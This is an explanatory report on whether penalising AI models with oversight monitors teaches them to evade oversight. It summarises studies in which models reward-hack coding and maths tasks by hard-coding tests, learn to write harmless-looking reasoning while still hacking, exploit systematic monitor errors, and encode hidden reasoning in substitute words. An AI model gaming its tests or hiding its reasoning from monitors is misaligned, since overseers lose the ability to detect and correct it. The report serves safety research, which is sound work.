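# Does training against monitors teach AI models to evade oversight?

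## What is training against a monitor, and what does control assume?

Training against a monitor means that an automated system checks an AI model's work for misbehaviour, and its verdict changes the reward the model learns from. The monitor can be another language model, a fixed rule, or a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Developers have reason to try this because monitors already catch a good deal of misbehaviour, and penalising what they catch might get rid of it. But a model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses, and both raise the reward by the same amount.

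The difference matters for AI control, a branch of safety research. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes control as designing safety measures that hold even when an AI system deliberately tries to subvert them. These measures rely on models being fairly weak at evasion. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* explains that researchers estimate a model's skill at subversion rather than assuming it is unlimited.

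### Rewards, cheating and written reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a small open model this way on programming problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the algorithm compared each solution's reward with those of the other seven.

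This is how reward hacking arises, which means earning reward through a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing what the designers intended. Zhou and Tao deliberately created such a flaw by basing the reward on one test that the model could see and withholding others. After a training run with no monitor, 98% of the model's solutions passed the visible test but failed at least one withheld test, mostly because the code contained the expected answer instead of a method for computing it. Reward hacking also occurs in larger models and with flaws that nobody planted. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the company's models became better at such exploits as they became more capable.

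The most advanced models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cautions in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that this text may not perfectly reflect what the network computes, though the two often correlate. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not score the text directly. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe the training as a search for chains of thought that make a well-rewarded answer likely. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that because nobody rewards the reasoning for looking good, it can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

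A monitor can read this reasoning, the output (an answer, or the actions of a model that uses tools), or the activations, which are the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it runs. Access to the reasoning greatly improves detection. Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o monitor a stronger model, one of OpenAI's frontier reasoning models, as it trained on coding tasks. They later used text searches to find instances of two widespread cheats. GPT-4o caught 95% of these instances when it could see the reasoning, actions and outputs, but 60% when it could see only the actions and outputs.

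A common monitor for activations is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to examples of good and bad behaviour. Zhou and Tao fitted one to a single layer of their model. In a check on stored solutions, the probe scored a cheating solution higher than an honest one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Watching and rewarding

In OpenAI's frontier run the monitor only watched. Its flags went to people, who repaired the flaws that the model was exploiting, and the monitor's verdict played no part in the reward. Training against a monitor puts the flag into the reward itself:

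r = r_task − λ·f

Here r_task is the reward for the task, f is the flag (1 if the monitor objects, 0 if it does not, or a suspicion score in between), and λ is the size of the penalty. Take a task worth 1 and a penalty of 1:

| Attempt | r_task | f | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution that works | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest solution that fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest solution that works, with a false alarm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
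| Cheat that the monitor catches | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheat that the monitor misses | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An honest success and an undetected cheat receive the same reward. A false alarm also creates an incentive for the model to change how its reasoning reads, even when it has done nothing wrong.

If the monitor catches a share p of all cheats and the penalty is λ, a cheat that always passes the tests earns 1 − λp on average. With λ = 1 and p = 0.95, that is 0.05. An honest approach that works three times in ten earns 0.30, leaving false alarms aside, so training favours honesty. But if the model happens to find a way of writing its reasoning that lets the monitor catch only one cheat in ten, cheating earns 0.90. A heavier penalty does not remove the problem, because an uncaught cheat still earns the full 1.

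Baker and colleagues argue that any cheating that survives training against a monitor will be cheating the monitor misses, and that the mix of good and bad behaviour depends on which is easier to learn and earns more reward. In their experiment, the model cheated less than before but kept cheating almost undetected, which they called obfuscated reward hacking.

Experiments differ in how they use the monitor's output. Baker and colleagues rewarded only attempts that passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. Zhou and Tao subtracted their probe's score from the reward and also added it to the loss, which training directly minimizes. Adding the score to the loss gives the algorithm much more detailed guidance, because it can calculate which changes inside the network would lower the score, whereas a reward only ranks completed attempts.

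In practice, even a monitor used only for watching can influence what training rewards. If staff repair only the flaws that the monitor reveals, the cheats it misses still earn reward, and over time training could favour them. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility about their own frontier runs, though they had found no evidence of it.

### What evasion consists of

A model can evade oversight in at least four ways: it can leave things unsaid, work without written reasoning, shape the reasoning it writes, or compute inside text that appears to be about something else. It can improve at one of these without improving at the others.

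Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal misbehaviour. The first is propensity, meaning that a model tends to write down its plan even when it doesn't need to. The second is need, meaning that the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. Propensity is the weaker protection because a model can lose the habit of mentioning something without gaining any new ability, and a monitor that relied on that habit will then miss the misbehaviour.

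The need to reason aloud comes from the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. The model can send a late layer's result back to an earlier layer only by writing it down as a token, which then enters the first layer on the next pass. So a long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, must at some point go through the text. Korbak and colleagues add that people can by default understand this text, because models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words as humans do. They call the combination the externalized reasoning property.

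A model's no-CoT capability is how hard a task it can do without writing out any reasoning. Misbehaviour within this limit need not leave any trace in the chain of thought, so *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for tests showing that a model could not cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought. Baker and colleagues expect larger models to need less written reasoning for the same performance, because they do more computation per token, so the limit could rise as models grow. An architecture that let a model reason at any length in its internal states might remove the limit altogether. The taxonomy in *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* calls such reasoning neuralese.

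Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. Some dangerous acts may require little reasoning, and even on a hard task, a model might write out only the innocent part of its reasoning. They also could not tell how much of monitoring's success so far came from models needing to reason in text and how much from their propensity to do so.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that the second of these cautions applies in practice. They counted a chain of thought as necessary only if the model, answering directly, gave the target answer less than 1% of the time. They gave models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families difficult medical cases with and without a detail about the patient, and used the change in success rate to calculate the minimum share of correct answers that depended on that detail. For example,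 if a detail raises the success rate from 40% to 50%, at least a fifth of the correct answers depended on it.

On one diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a chain of thought, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. Nothing in the experiment rewarded the omission. Possibly the model needs written reasoning to reach the diagnosis but can take the patient's sex into account in a single pass. Bürger and colleagues also found failures where the model could not handle the detail separately from its written reasoning. They expect monitoring to become reliable only for behaviour that itself requires many consecutive steps, and only if training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, the model has no strong ability to control it, and the text stays legible.

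Control over the written reasoning is the third component of evasion. CoT controllability is how often a model can shape its chain of thought as instructed while still doing the task. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured it with instructions such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words, and found low scores in every model tested. Following such instructions is an imperfect proxy for hiding a plan while carrying it out, and OpenAI notes that its test could be too harsh or too lenient.

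In steganographic reasoning, a model works through a hidden problem inside text that appears to be about something else. *NEST*, a study of whether models can do this, describes two skills that have to operate in a single pass through the network: working out the next step of the hidden problem, and fitting the result into a coherent text that answers an unrelated question. This is harder than steganographic messaging, where the model already knows the information and only has to hide it. It also differs from encoded reasoning in the narrow sense, where the model works in substitute or illegible terms without trying to look innocent. A monitor may fail to decode such text but can at least detect that something is odd. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* uses "encoded reasoning" more broadly, for a class that includes steganography.

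Leaving things unsaid is mostly a matter of propensity. The other components are matters of ability: what a model could hide if it had to reason to succeed. From outside, a model that has become less inclined to state its reasoning can look just like one that has become better at hiding it. Baker and colleagues point out that when no available monitor can predict a behaviour from the reasoning, the relevant information may be absent, or it may be in a form that none of the monitors can read.

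### The thesis and its rivals

This report tests the thesis that evasion stays weak until some training signal rewards it. The argument for it is that ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward depends only on the result, gives a model no reason to practise hiding its reasoning. If plain language is the most useful medium for reaching right answers, training will reinforce its use. Adding a monitor to the reward changes this, because concealment can then raise the reward.

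The unusually high controllability of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, is a hint in this direction. In a reply under Chen, McCarthy and colleagues' *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, one of the team guessed that earlier Claude models may have undergone training pressure on their chains of thought. The same reply offered another explanation, that newer models have gone through more reinforcement learning, which lowers controllability. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know why controllability is low at all, so the "default" in the thesis is an unexplained observation.

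One rival view is that evasion grows with general capability, whether or not anyone trains against a monitor. A likely cause is no-CoT capability, the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning, since a model with more of it has less need to write. Korbak and colleagues also warn that more advanced models, aware of their situation, may learn to reason aloud less and to obscure the reasoning they can't avoid writing. If this view is right, keeping monitors out of the reward delays evasion but does not preserve the weakness at evasion that control depends on.

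The other rival view is that training against a monitor changes what models say more than what they can hide. Baker and colleagues themselves offer some support for it. The cheats in their experiment were simple and worked only because the monitor read the reasoning and not the actions. They think that more complex cheats may be much harder to carry out without explicit reasoning. On this view, a laboratory that trains against a monitor loses the warnings it got when models wrote out their plans merely from habit, which is a real loss, but it still gets warnings when a model has to write out its reasoning to carry out a cheat.

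These accounts may be compatible, since capability might drive no-CoT reasoning while monitor training drives silence. A fall in the monitor's catch rate doesn't show whether the model has learned silence or concealment, because either would lower the rate. Researchers can distinguish the two by using a task where the model has to write out its reasoning to succeed, including at the dishonest part. If a model trained against a monitor fails at the task, or succeeds only with reasoning that the monitor flags, it has probably learned little more than silence. If it succeeds without being flagged, and the same model could not do so before that training, then the training has taught it concealment.

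## What happens when a monitor of reasoning is put into the reward?

When a monitor's flag lowers the reward, the misbehaviour that is easiest for the monitor to catch disappears first. Either honest work or obfuscated reward hacking may replace it. Research on this effect began with an experiment that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. As Zhou and Tao describe it, the experiment showed that penalising suspicious reasoning can make the visible signs of hacking fade sooner than the hacking itself.

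### How hacks survive the penalty

Suppose a coding model has found a hack and often mentions it in its reasoning. The developers add a monitor to the reward, and it flags most attempts to use the hack. Flagged attempts lose their reward, so training makes them less likely. Overt hacking and the number of flags both fall.

But the attempts vary in their wording, and the monitor misses more of the hacks whose reasoning barely mentions the shortcut or leaves it out. A hack that it misses gets the full reward. The algorithm scores an attempt as a whole, so it raises the probability of everything in a successful one, including the reasoning before the hack. Over many updates, hacks with unflagged reasoning become common. The monitor then flags few attempts and its penalty hardly affects the reward, so training continues much as it would without a monitor. The number of flags would also be low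 if the model had become honest.

None of this requires the model to know that a monitor exists. Zhou and Tao gave the model neither the monitor's score nor any description of the monitor, and the reward alone was enough to produce these effects.

### A worked example

The numbers are invented for illustration. An honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time and never triggers the monitor. A hack always earns the task reward of 1. The penalty λ is also 1, and the monitor flags 90% of overt hacks but only 10% of concealed ones. As before, a hack earns 1 − λp on average, where p is the chance that the monitor flags it. The last column shows the same setup with easier problems, where honest attempts succeed 95% of the time.

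| Kind of attempt | Chance of a flag | Average reward, hard problems | Average reward, easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0% | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Overt hack | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Concealed hack | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On the hard problems, concealed hacking gets three times as much reward as honesty. On the easy problems, honesty gets slightly more. The two are equal when the honest success rate matches the concealed hack's average reward, which is 90% here. The same monitor with the same penalty can therefore push a model towards honesty on problems it can solve and towards concealment on problems it mostly can't.

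A larger penalty lowers the success rate at which honesty earns more than concealed hacking. With λ = 10, a concealed hack earns 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0 on average, so honesty earns more even at a 30% success rate. But the larger penalty also applies to false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, honesty earns 0.3 − 10 × 0.05 = −0.2, which is less than concealed hacking earns. A better-concealed hack that the monitor catches only 1% of the time would still earn 0.9.

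These averages also apply only if the model produces concealed hacks, because training can reinforce only what the model has sampled. Suppose the algorithm compares a group of eight attempts at each problem, and one attempt in a thousand is a concealed hack. A run of 5,000 groups will include about 40 that contain one. If the rate is one in a million, the same run has only about a 4% chance of producing even one concealed hack, so the 0.90 in the table will probably never influence training.

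The effect of a concealed hack depends on the other seven attempts. If they are all overt hacks that lost their reward, the concealed hack scores about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average, and the algorithm reinforces it strongly. If they are all honest successes, all eight attempts score 1 and the algorithm favours none of them. So easier problems help in a second way, because honest successes earn the same reward as a concealed hack.

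A model's weakness at evasion also offers some protection, because the reward can't reinforce concealment unless the model sometimes produces a form of it that at least partly succeeds. By chance, a model is much more likely to leave a sentence out of its reasoning than to carry out a hidden calculation.

### Testing the arithmetic

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, made a similar comparison using measured success rates. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on coding problems where it could pass by overwriting the tests. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that passed earned 3.0 more. Against a monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack would earn 0.5 for compiling, plus 3.0 in the one case in ten that the monitor missed, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt would earn about 1.25 on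 average, since about 35% of honest attempts succeeded and some lost reward to false alarms.

Honesty should therefore be the better strategy at a success rate only slightly higher than the one in the illustration. The results matched this calculation, but only when the monitor's errors were random. Wong and colleagues built that monitor by flipping one in ten of the correct labels at random, so writing a hack differently could not lower its chance of being flagged, which rules out the table's third row.

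Real monitors make systematic errors, and a model can learn them. When Wong and colleagues penalised the model using a probe or a language-model judge, most runs still ended in hacking, even though these monitors had looked accurate before training. Monitors with random errors that were right only 70% of the time did as well or better. The experiment did not directly test monitoring of written reasoning, because the model trained without a chain of thought and the monitors read its outputs or activations. But the results suggest that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how it will perform in the reward.

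The same experiments support the prediction about easier problems. On a set where the model initially solved 20% of the problems, every unmonitored run ended in hacking. On a set where it initially solved 49%, 60% of unmonitored runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Easier problems reduced hacking in monitored runs as well. Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the runs on the easiest set to see whether the hacking had only been delayed, and found little change.

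The size of the penalty matters too. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the larger Qwen3-8B on programming problems, with a prompt to make the tests pass by any means necessary. Their main monitor used the model's activations to produce a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and they subtracted λ times this score from the reward. At λ = 1, a hack with a suspicion score of 0.9 still earns 0.1, more than an honest failure. Over 120 training steps, hacks made up 82% of passing solutions with no monitor, 81% at λ = 0.5 and 30% at λ = 1. At λ = 2 or 10, the share was between 1% and 5%.

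A model can therefore still hack openly under a monitor if the penalty is too small to outweigh the reward from hacking. Wong and colleagues also found that when penalties were light and infrequent, their model learned to hack without first learning to evade the monitor.

A heavy penalty did not prevent hacking when the monitor was easy to fool. Jiang and colleagues also tried a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the finished files, with λ = 10. At first, it ranked a hack as more suspicious than an honest solution 96% of the time. By step 240, this had fallen to 14%, far worse than guessing, and hacks had returned to 46% of passing solutions. The classifier scored 339 of 344 hacks below 0.5. With another classifier, which also used structural features of the code, hacking was about 1% over the same 240 steps. The weakness the model exploited in the first classifier therefore did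 not extend to every way of reading the files.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) isolates the mechanism in six toy environments with a very small language model. Each environment has a hack with two versions, only one of which the monitor can detect. Without intervention, the model settled on the detectable version, and penalties failed to suppress the undetectable one. The researchers tuned the environments to produce this pattern, so the result confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't show how often it would arise elsewhere.

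### Obfuscated reasoning in open models

Outside researchers could not inspect or rerun OpenAI's experiment because it used the company's own models and infrastructure. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, an ICML 2026 paper, reproduces the effect on open models. The reward combined task success with the verdict of a monitor that read the reasoning. In two environments, the models learned to write reasoning that looked harmless while they continued to hack.

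The first environment uses Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a public set of short Python exercises, and an honest solution can earn the reward. In the second, Largest Island, only hacking earns the reward. It shares its name with a puzzle from the Reasoning Gym collection. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* used that puzzle with a checking program that the model could run on its answers.

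In Largest Island, the honest success rate is effectively zero, so even the overt hack in the worked example would earn more than an honest attempt. A model that keeps hacking there shows that it can find reasoning the monitor will accept, but it had no viable honest alternative. MBPP is more worrying because the model could have earned reward by solving the exercises.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Anwar and colleagues planted a flaw in the grading that gave any negative number the same task reward as the right answer. A second language model checked the chain of thought for signs of hacking, and its verdict also counted towards the reward. The trained model wrote what looked like a genuine attempt at the problem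 and then gave a hacked answer. To encourage hacking, they kept only the hardest questions, so honest attempts rarely earned anything. That puts their experiment near the hard end of the worked example, where concealment has the largest advantage.

In both studies the hacks were simple. A model can answer with a negative number without any reasoning, and it needs very little to hard-code the answer to a visible test. It can therefore fill its reasoning with an ordinary attempt at the problem and still use the hack. The studies are evidence that models can learn not to mention a hack, but only weak evidence about whether they can hide reasoning they need to reach an answer. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model under a similar penalty kept 96.5% accuracy by writing near-empty reasoning with no computation hidden in it.

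### What probes recovered

To separate evidence that is missing from the reasoning from evidence that a monitor misjudges, Anwar and colleagues use mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, and Y whether the output is a hack. For the best possible monitor, the gain in accuracy from reading the reasoning as well as the prompt is at most

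√(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning carries about the hack beyond what the prompt already reveals. If training drives this to zero, no monitor can gain anything from reading the reasoning, however capable it is.

Even if the information remains, a real monitor can fall short of the ideal for two reasons. It may fail to predict the model's output from the reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap, or it may misjudge whether that output is a hack, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models have little capacity for steganographic reasoning.

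The language-model judges in the study by Wong and colleagues read the finished code, including the overwritten tests, so they must have failed by misjudging what they saw. In three runs that the team examined, the accuracy of the judge used in the reward fell by 43%, and that of three other judges that played no part in the training fell by 30% to 34%. The model had apparently found weaknesses that language-model judges share, so a second judge of the same kind would have been a poor check on the first. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger or better-prompted judges might not have these weaknesses, and the more capable judges they tried in the reward did lose less accuracy.

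With a monitor that reads only the chain of thought, the evidence of a hack could be gone from the text, so *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* looked for it in the model's activations. After the model had learned to fool the text monitor, linear probes on the activations at the reasoning tokens still caught a large share of the hacks. The network therefore still carried information about the hack while the model was writing harmless-looking reasoning. The paper also found that hacking made the activations during the reasoning diverge from those during the answer, as one might expect when the reasoning describes one approach and the answer takes another.

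High recall is useful only if false alarms are rare, since a probe that flagged everything would catch every hack. What probes detect is also uncertain. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, researchers removed passages that openly revealed a behaviour, such as system prompts or parts of the chain of thought. The probes' scores on a standard measure of detection fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. So a probe that outperforms a text monitor might be picking up faint cues in the wording that the text monitor missed, and further training could remove those cues too.

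Jiang and colleagues got a comparable result. After the word-frequency classifier failed, they applied an activation monitor that had not been used in that training run, and it flagged 96% of the hacks. In both studies, though, the reward put pressure only on the text. When Wong and colleagues put a probe's output into the reward, the model first exploited errors the probe already made. Once hacking was dominant, the model's internal representations also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score, even though the training algorithm received only the penalty and no information about how the probe worked. The probes in the other two studies may have kept working because nobody had trained against them.

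### The same score from honest and hacking runs

Zhou and Tao found that a low monitor score can accompany very different amounts of hacking. This matters because developers who train against a monitor will probably take a low score as a good sign. The study used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and MBPP programming problems, in an environment adapted from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026). As before, a hack is a solution that passes the visible test but fails a withheld one.

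Besides the probe, Zhou and Tao used two monitors that estimate how early in its reasoning a model has settled on its answer. The approach builds on the observation in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* that models hack when the loophole is easier than the task, so a hacking model can reach its reward with less reasoning. They cut the chain of thought short, made a frozen copy of the model answer immediately, and checked how often this answer matched the one in the full attempt. One monitor combined the results of five cuts between 10% and 90% of the way through, and the other used a single cut at 25%. A score of 1 means the model had settled early, and 0 means its final answer had not yet appeared.

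Before training, the two monitors were 75% and 73% likely to rank a hack above a solution that passed every test. A language-model judge that read the reasoning and code was 50.5% likely to do so, about the same as guessing, so Zhou and Tao never put it in the reward.

Zhou and Tao then trained three models against each monitor. The three runs for each monitor used the same exercises, settings and data order, and differed only in the random seed, which controls the starting values of the trainable weights and the sampling of attempts. After training, they examined 128 solutions from each run. Judging by the samples they checked by hand in the three low-hacking runs, nearly all the solutions not counted in the last two columns were genuine attempts that failed the visible test.

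| Monitor in the reward | Seed | Median monitor score | Hacks | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five cuts | 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five cuts | 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One cut | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| One cut | 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One cut | 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

In three of the six monitored runs, the model hacked almost as much as it did with no monitor. The median monitor score doesn't reveal this, because all six look like successes compared with the unmonitored run, which had a 98% hack rate and a median score of 1. The mean score doesn't reveal it either. Of the three runs with the single-cut monitor, the hacking run had the lowest mean, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 for the others.

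In the hacking runs, the model satisfied the monitor by settling on its answer later in the text, but it still hacked. In two of these runs, nearly all the hacks were the familiar hard-coding of the visible test. In the third, most were of another kind, which Zhou and Tao did not describe.

The other three runs did better, but 9% to 16% of their solutions were still hacks. Of the solutions that passed the visible test in those runs, 70% to 79% also passed the withheld tests. Zhou and Tao call these runs mixed and don't claim that the monitor controlled the hacking. Hacking had not taken over in these runs when training stopped at step 120, but it might have later, since in one of the hacking runs it took over only at step 96.

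The design of the penalty partly explains the zeros. It applied only to attempts that settled earlier than the average of their group of eight. The model could always reduce it by settling a little later, and a group whose attempts all settled equally late received no penalty. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that this made a score near zero easy to reach. However, the design did not force low-hacking and high-hacking runs to end with the same score.

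The probe failed because it gave practically the same score to everything during training. Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the model's code, but in the training runs they read it after an added question about whether the model had responded truthfully. At that position its score was about one billionth from the first recorded step, so the model trained almost as if there were no monitor. Hacks made up 95% to 97% of solutions in all three runs with the probe. These runs show that a low score can come from a broken monitor as well as an evaded one, but not whether a working probe would have controlled the hacking.

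The study had three runs per monitor, so it shows that both outcomes can occur but not how likely each one is. All the runs also used a weak KL penalty, a term that keeps the model close to its starting version. Hacking and evasion were common under that condition in the experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues. The withheld tests distinguished the good runs from the bad ones, and the model never saw these tests, nor did they affect its reward. Developers can prepare a similar check for a flaw they already know about, but this is harder for a flaw they haven't discovered.

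## Can training teach a model to compute inside disguised text?

The models in the last section could use their hacks without reasoning about them, so they could fool the monitor by leaving the hacks out of the chain of thought. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, point out that Baker and colleagues never showed their model using the suppressed reasoning to compute anything. Some misbehaviour, such as carrying out a plan with many interdependent steps, would need reasoning. To hide that reasoning, a model would have to do it in text that the monitor accepts.

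### Three kinds of hidden text

Suppose a model has to add up a list of numbers too long to sum without writing down running totals, and a monitor flags any sign of those totals. Steganographic messaging doesn't help, because it can only hide a total the model already has. Encoded reasoning, such as a private shorthand, lets the model work out the sum, but the text looks out of place to a reader.

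Only steganographic reasoning gives the model a scratchpad that looks harmless. For example, an apparently ordinary answer about gardening could also contain hidden reasoning steps. Schulz and colleagues conclude that anyone who argues from the absence of dangerous reasoning in a chain of thought essentially has to rule out only this possibility.

The limit on what models can do without writing out their reasoning can change, though. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* found that frontier models can use irrelevant filler text to do extra computation before they answer. The experiments were synthetic, and the paper doesn't claim that this would get past a monitor in a realistic case.

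### Load-bearing reasoning in substitute words

The earliest of these results came from *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2024), which, according to Schulz and colleagues, showed that messaging in disguised text can emerge under reinforcement learning against a monitor.

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, June 2025) gave the first demonstration of encoded reasoning that a model relies on to reach its answers. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks that it does much better with written reasoning. Their monitor was a fixed list of forbidden strings, and each use of one in the chain of thought lowered the reward. They also penalised very short responses, so the model could not avoid the forbidden strings by writing almost nothing.

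In one task, the model had to multiply but was banned from using the usual words and symbols for multiplication. The researchers expanded the list of banned terms twice, eventually to about 70, and each time the model found another way to write the same thing. A language model reading this reasoning could probably have followed it easily.

In the other task, the word ban was harder to get around with synonyms. The model was told which side of a coin was up at the start and whether each of several flips landed on the same side as before. It had to give the final side, but the names of both sides were on the forbidden list. In the run that succeeded, the model settled on arbitrary substitutes for the two names and kept tracking the coin.

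To test whether the model was using these substitutes, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of its reasoning, including the state after the first flip, which they always set to the same value. Accuracy fell from 98% to 55% or 56%, depending on the value. It stayed at 98% when they supplied the same opening words without a state. A fixed value would be right by chance in about half of the problems, so a model that relied on it completely would score about 50%, which is close to the result.

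Skaf and colleagues call this reasoning steganographic because their monitor could not detect it. Schulz and colleagues class it as encoded reasoning because the text did not pretend to be about something else. The second classification fits the question here better, because the monitor only checked for a list of strings, which is a very weak test of whether text is disguised.

Even this simple code was hard for the model to find. Only one of three coin runs converged within its six hours, despite settings chosen to encourage variety in the model's attempts. The model learned faster when the prompt suggested a code or when the researchers added ready-made successful solutions to the training batches. It could apparently use a code long before it was likely to find one on its own. In an earlier write-up, *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, the team said it was surprised by the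 difficulty.

In their third experiment, Skaf and colleagues examined whether the habit spreads. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about what characters in a story know and believe, and penalised it for using certain characters' names in its reasoning. They then tested it on stories with names that had never appeared in training. The model avoided and replaced those names too, almost as soon as it began doing so for the penalised ones. The researchers raise the possibility that a penalty on something trivial, such as swearing, could therefore teach a model to obscure more than its developers intended, but they did not test this.

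The evidence here is weaker than for the coin. The team did not repeat the overwriting test, and it judged by hand what counted as an encoded name. Some of its published samples look more like confusion about which character is which than like a code. However, performance fell when names had nearly vanished from the reasoning and recovered as the replacements became more common, which suggests that the model needed some way to refer to the characters.

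### Hiding and computing at the same time

Messaging and encoded reasoning have both emerged under pressure from a monitor, so one might expect steganographic reasoning to emerge next. Schulz and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by training models to do all three.

The study switched off the model's chain of thought and tested its output instead. The model had to answer an ordinary request and, in the same answer, record a hidden state that changed at every step of a side task. This design prevents a model's poor control over its chain of thought from being mistaken for an inability to compute inside disguised text. The study therefore measures whether models can learn the skill at all. To use the skill in its chain of thought, a model would also need enough control over its reasoning.

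In the reinforcement learning runs, GPT-5-mini read each answer and gave it a suspicion score s from 1 to 10. The reward was

R = 0.1·f + a·d, with d = 1 − (1 − c)(s − 1)/9

where f is 1 for a correctly formatted answer, a is the share of hidden states that could be decoded correctly, and c sets how much of the accuracy reward survives the worst suspicion score. With c = 0.1, a perfectly accurate answer keeps all of that reward at s = 1 and a tenth of it at s = 10. GPT-5-mini did not know which encoding it was looking for. A monitor that did could have decoded most of them directly, so a low score means only that the text looks normal to a capable reader.

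The table gives the results for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The percentages are encoding accuracy, the share of hidden states decoded correctly. Guessing would score 50% in the first two rows and 33% in the last.

| Training | Messaging | Encoded reasoning | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, encoding supplied | Near 100% in about 100 steps | Near 100% almost at once | 69% at step 760 |
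| Reinforcement learning, model designs the encoding | 99% within 140 steps | 98% within 100 steps | 54–59% from step 100 to step 280 |
| Supervised training, encoding supplied | 95% after 500 steps | 100% by step 100 | 95% after 10,200 steps |

The 69% overstates what the model had learned. The model had to record five states, and by the end of training it always got the first right but was near chance from the third onwards. A model that got two right and guessed the other three would average 70%. Schulz and colleagues think the model worked out the first state or two silently and then wrote them down, which is only messaging. The messaging run faced the same monitor and the same discount, so the pressure to look innocent doesn't explain the failure.

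Frontier models given only instructions and examples failed in the same way. The team tested eight of them with encodings that could go into any text, and on the harder of two side tasks, none did better with steganographic reasoning than when answering directly. *NEST* also tested prompted models and found no successes in 83 trials on mathematics and maze problems, though Claude Opus 4.5 showed some ability on simple counting.

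An earlier positive result also looks doubtful now. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a hidden state slightly better when told to conceal its working (about 76% versus 72%). GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability, and two improved. Roughly half of the gain came from the instructions, which happened to explain the task better than the comparison prompt did. The rest of the gain was real, but it can't have come from disguised computation, because the models' text did not contain the hidden states.

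The models may have failed under reinforcement learning only because they never happened to produce the right behaviour. Supervised training avoids this problem by showing the model thousands of correct examples. Schulz and colleagues used it to train six models with 30 billion to 975 billion parameters. They trained the largest on one side task and each of the others on two. In six of the eleven cases, the model learned steganographic reasoning, but took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as it had needed for messaging. In the other five, the model had not learned it by the end of the run.

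Models that did learn the skill could learn it suddenly. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't get any complete sequence right until step 4,300, and it was still below 10% at around step 9,500. It then passed 90% within about 900 steps. Testing it at step 9,000 would have given little reason to expect such a rapid improvement.

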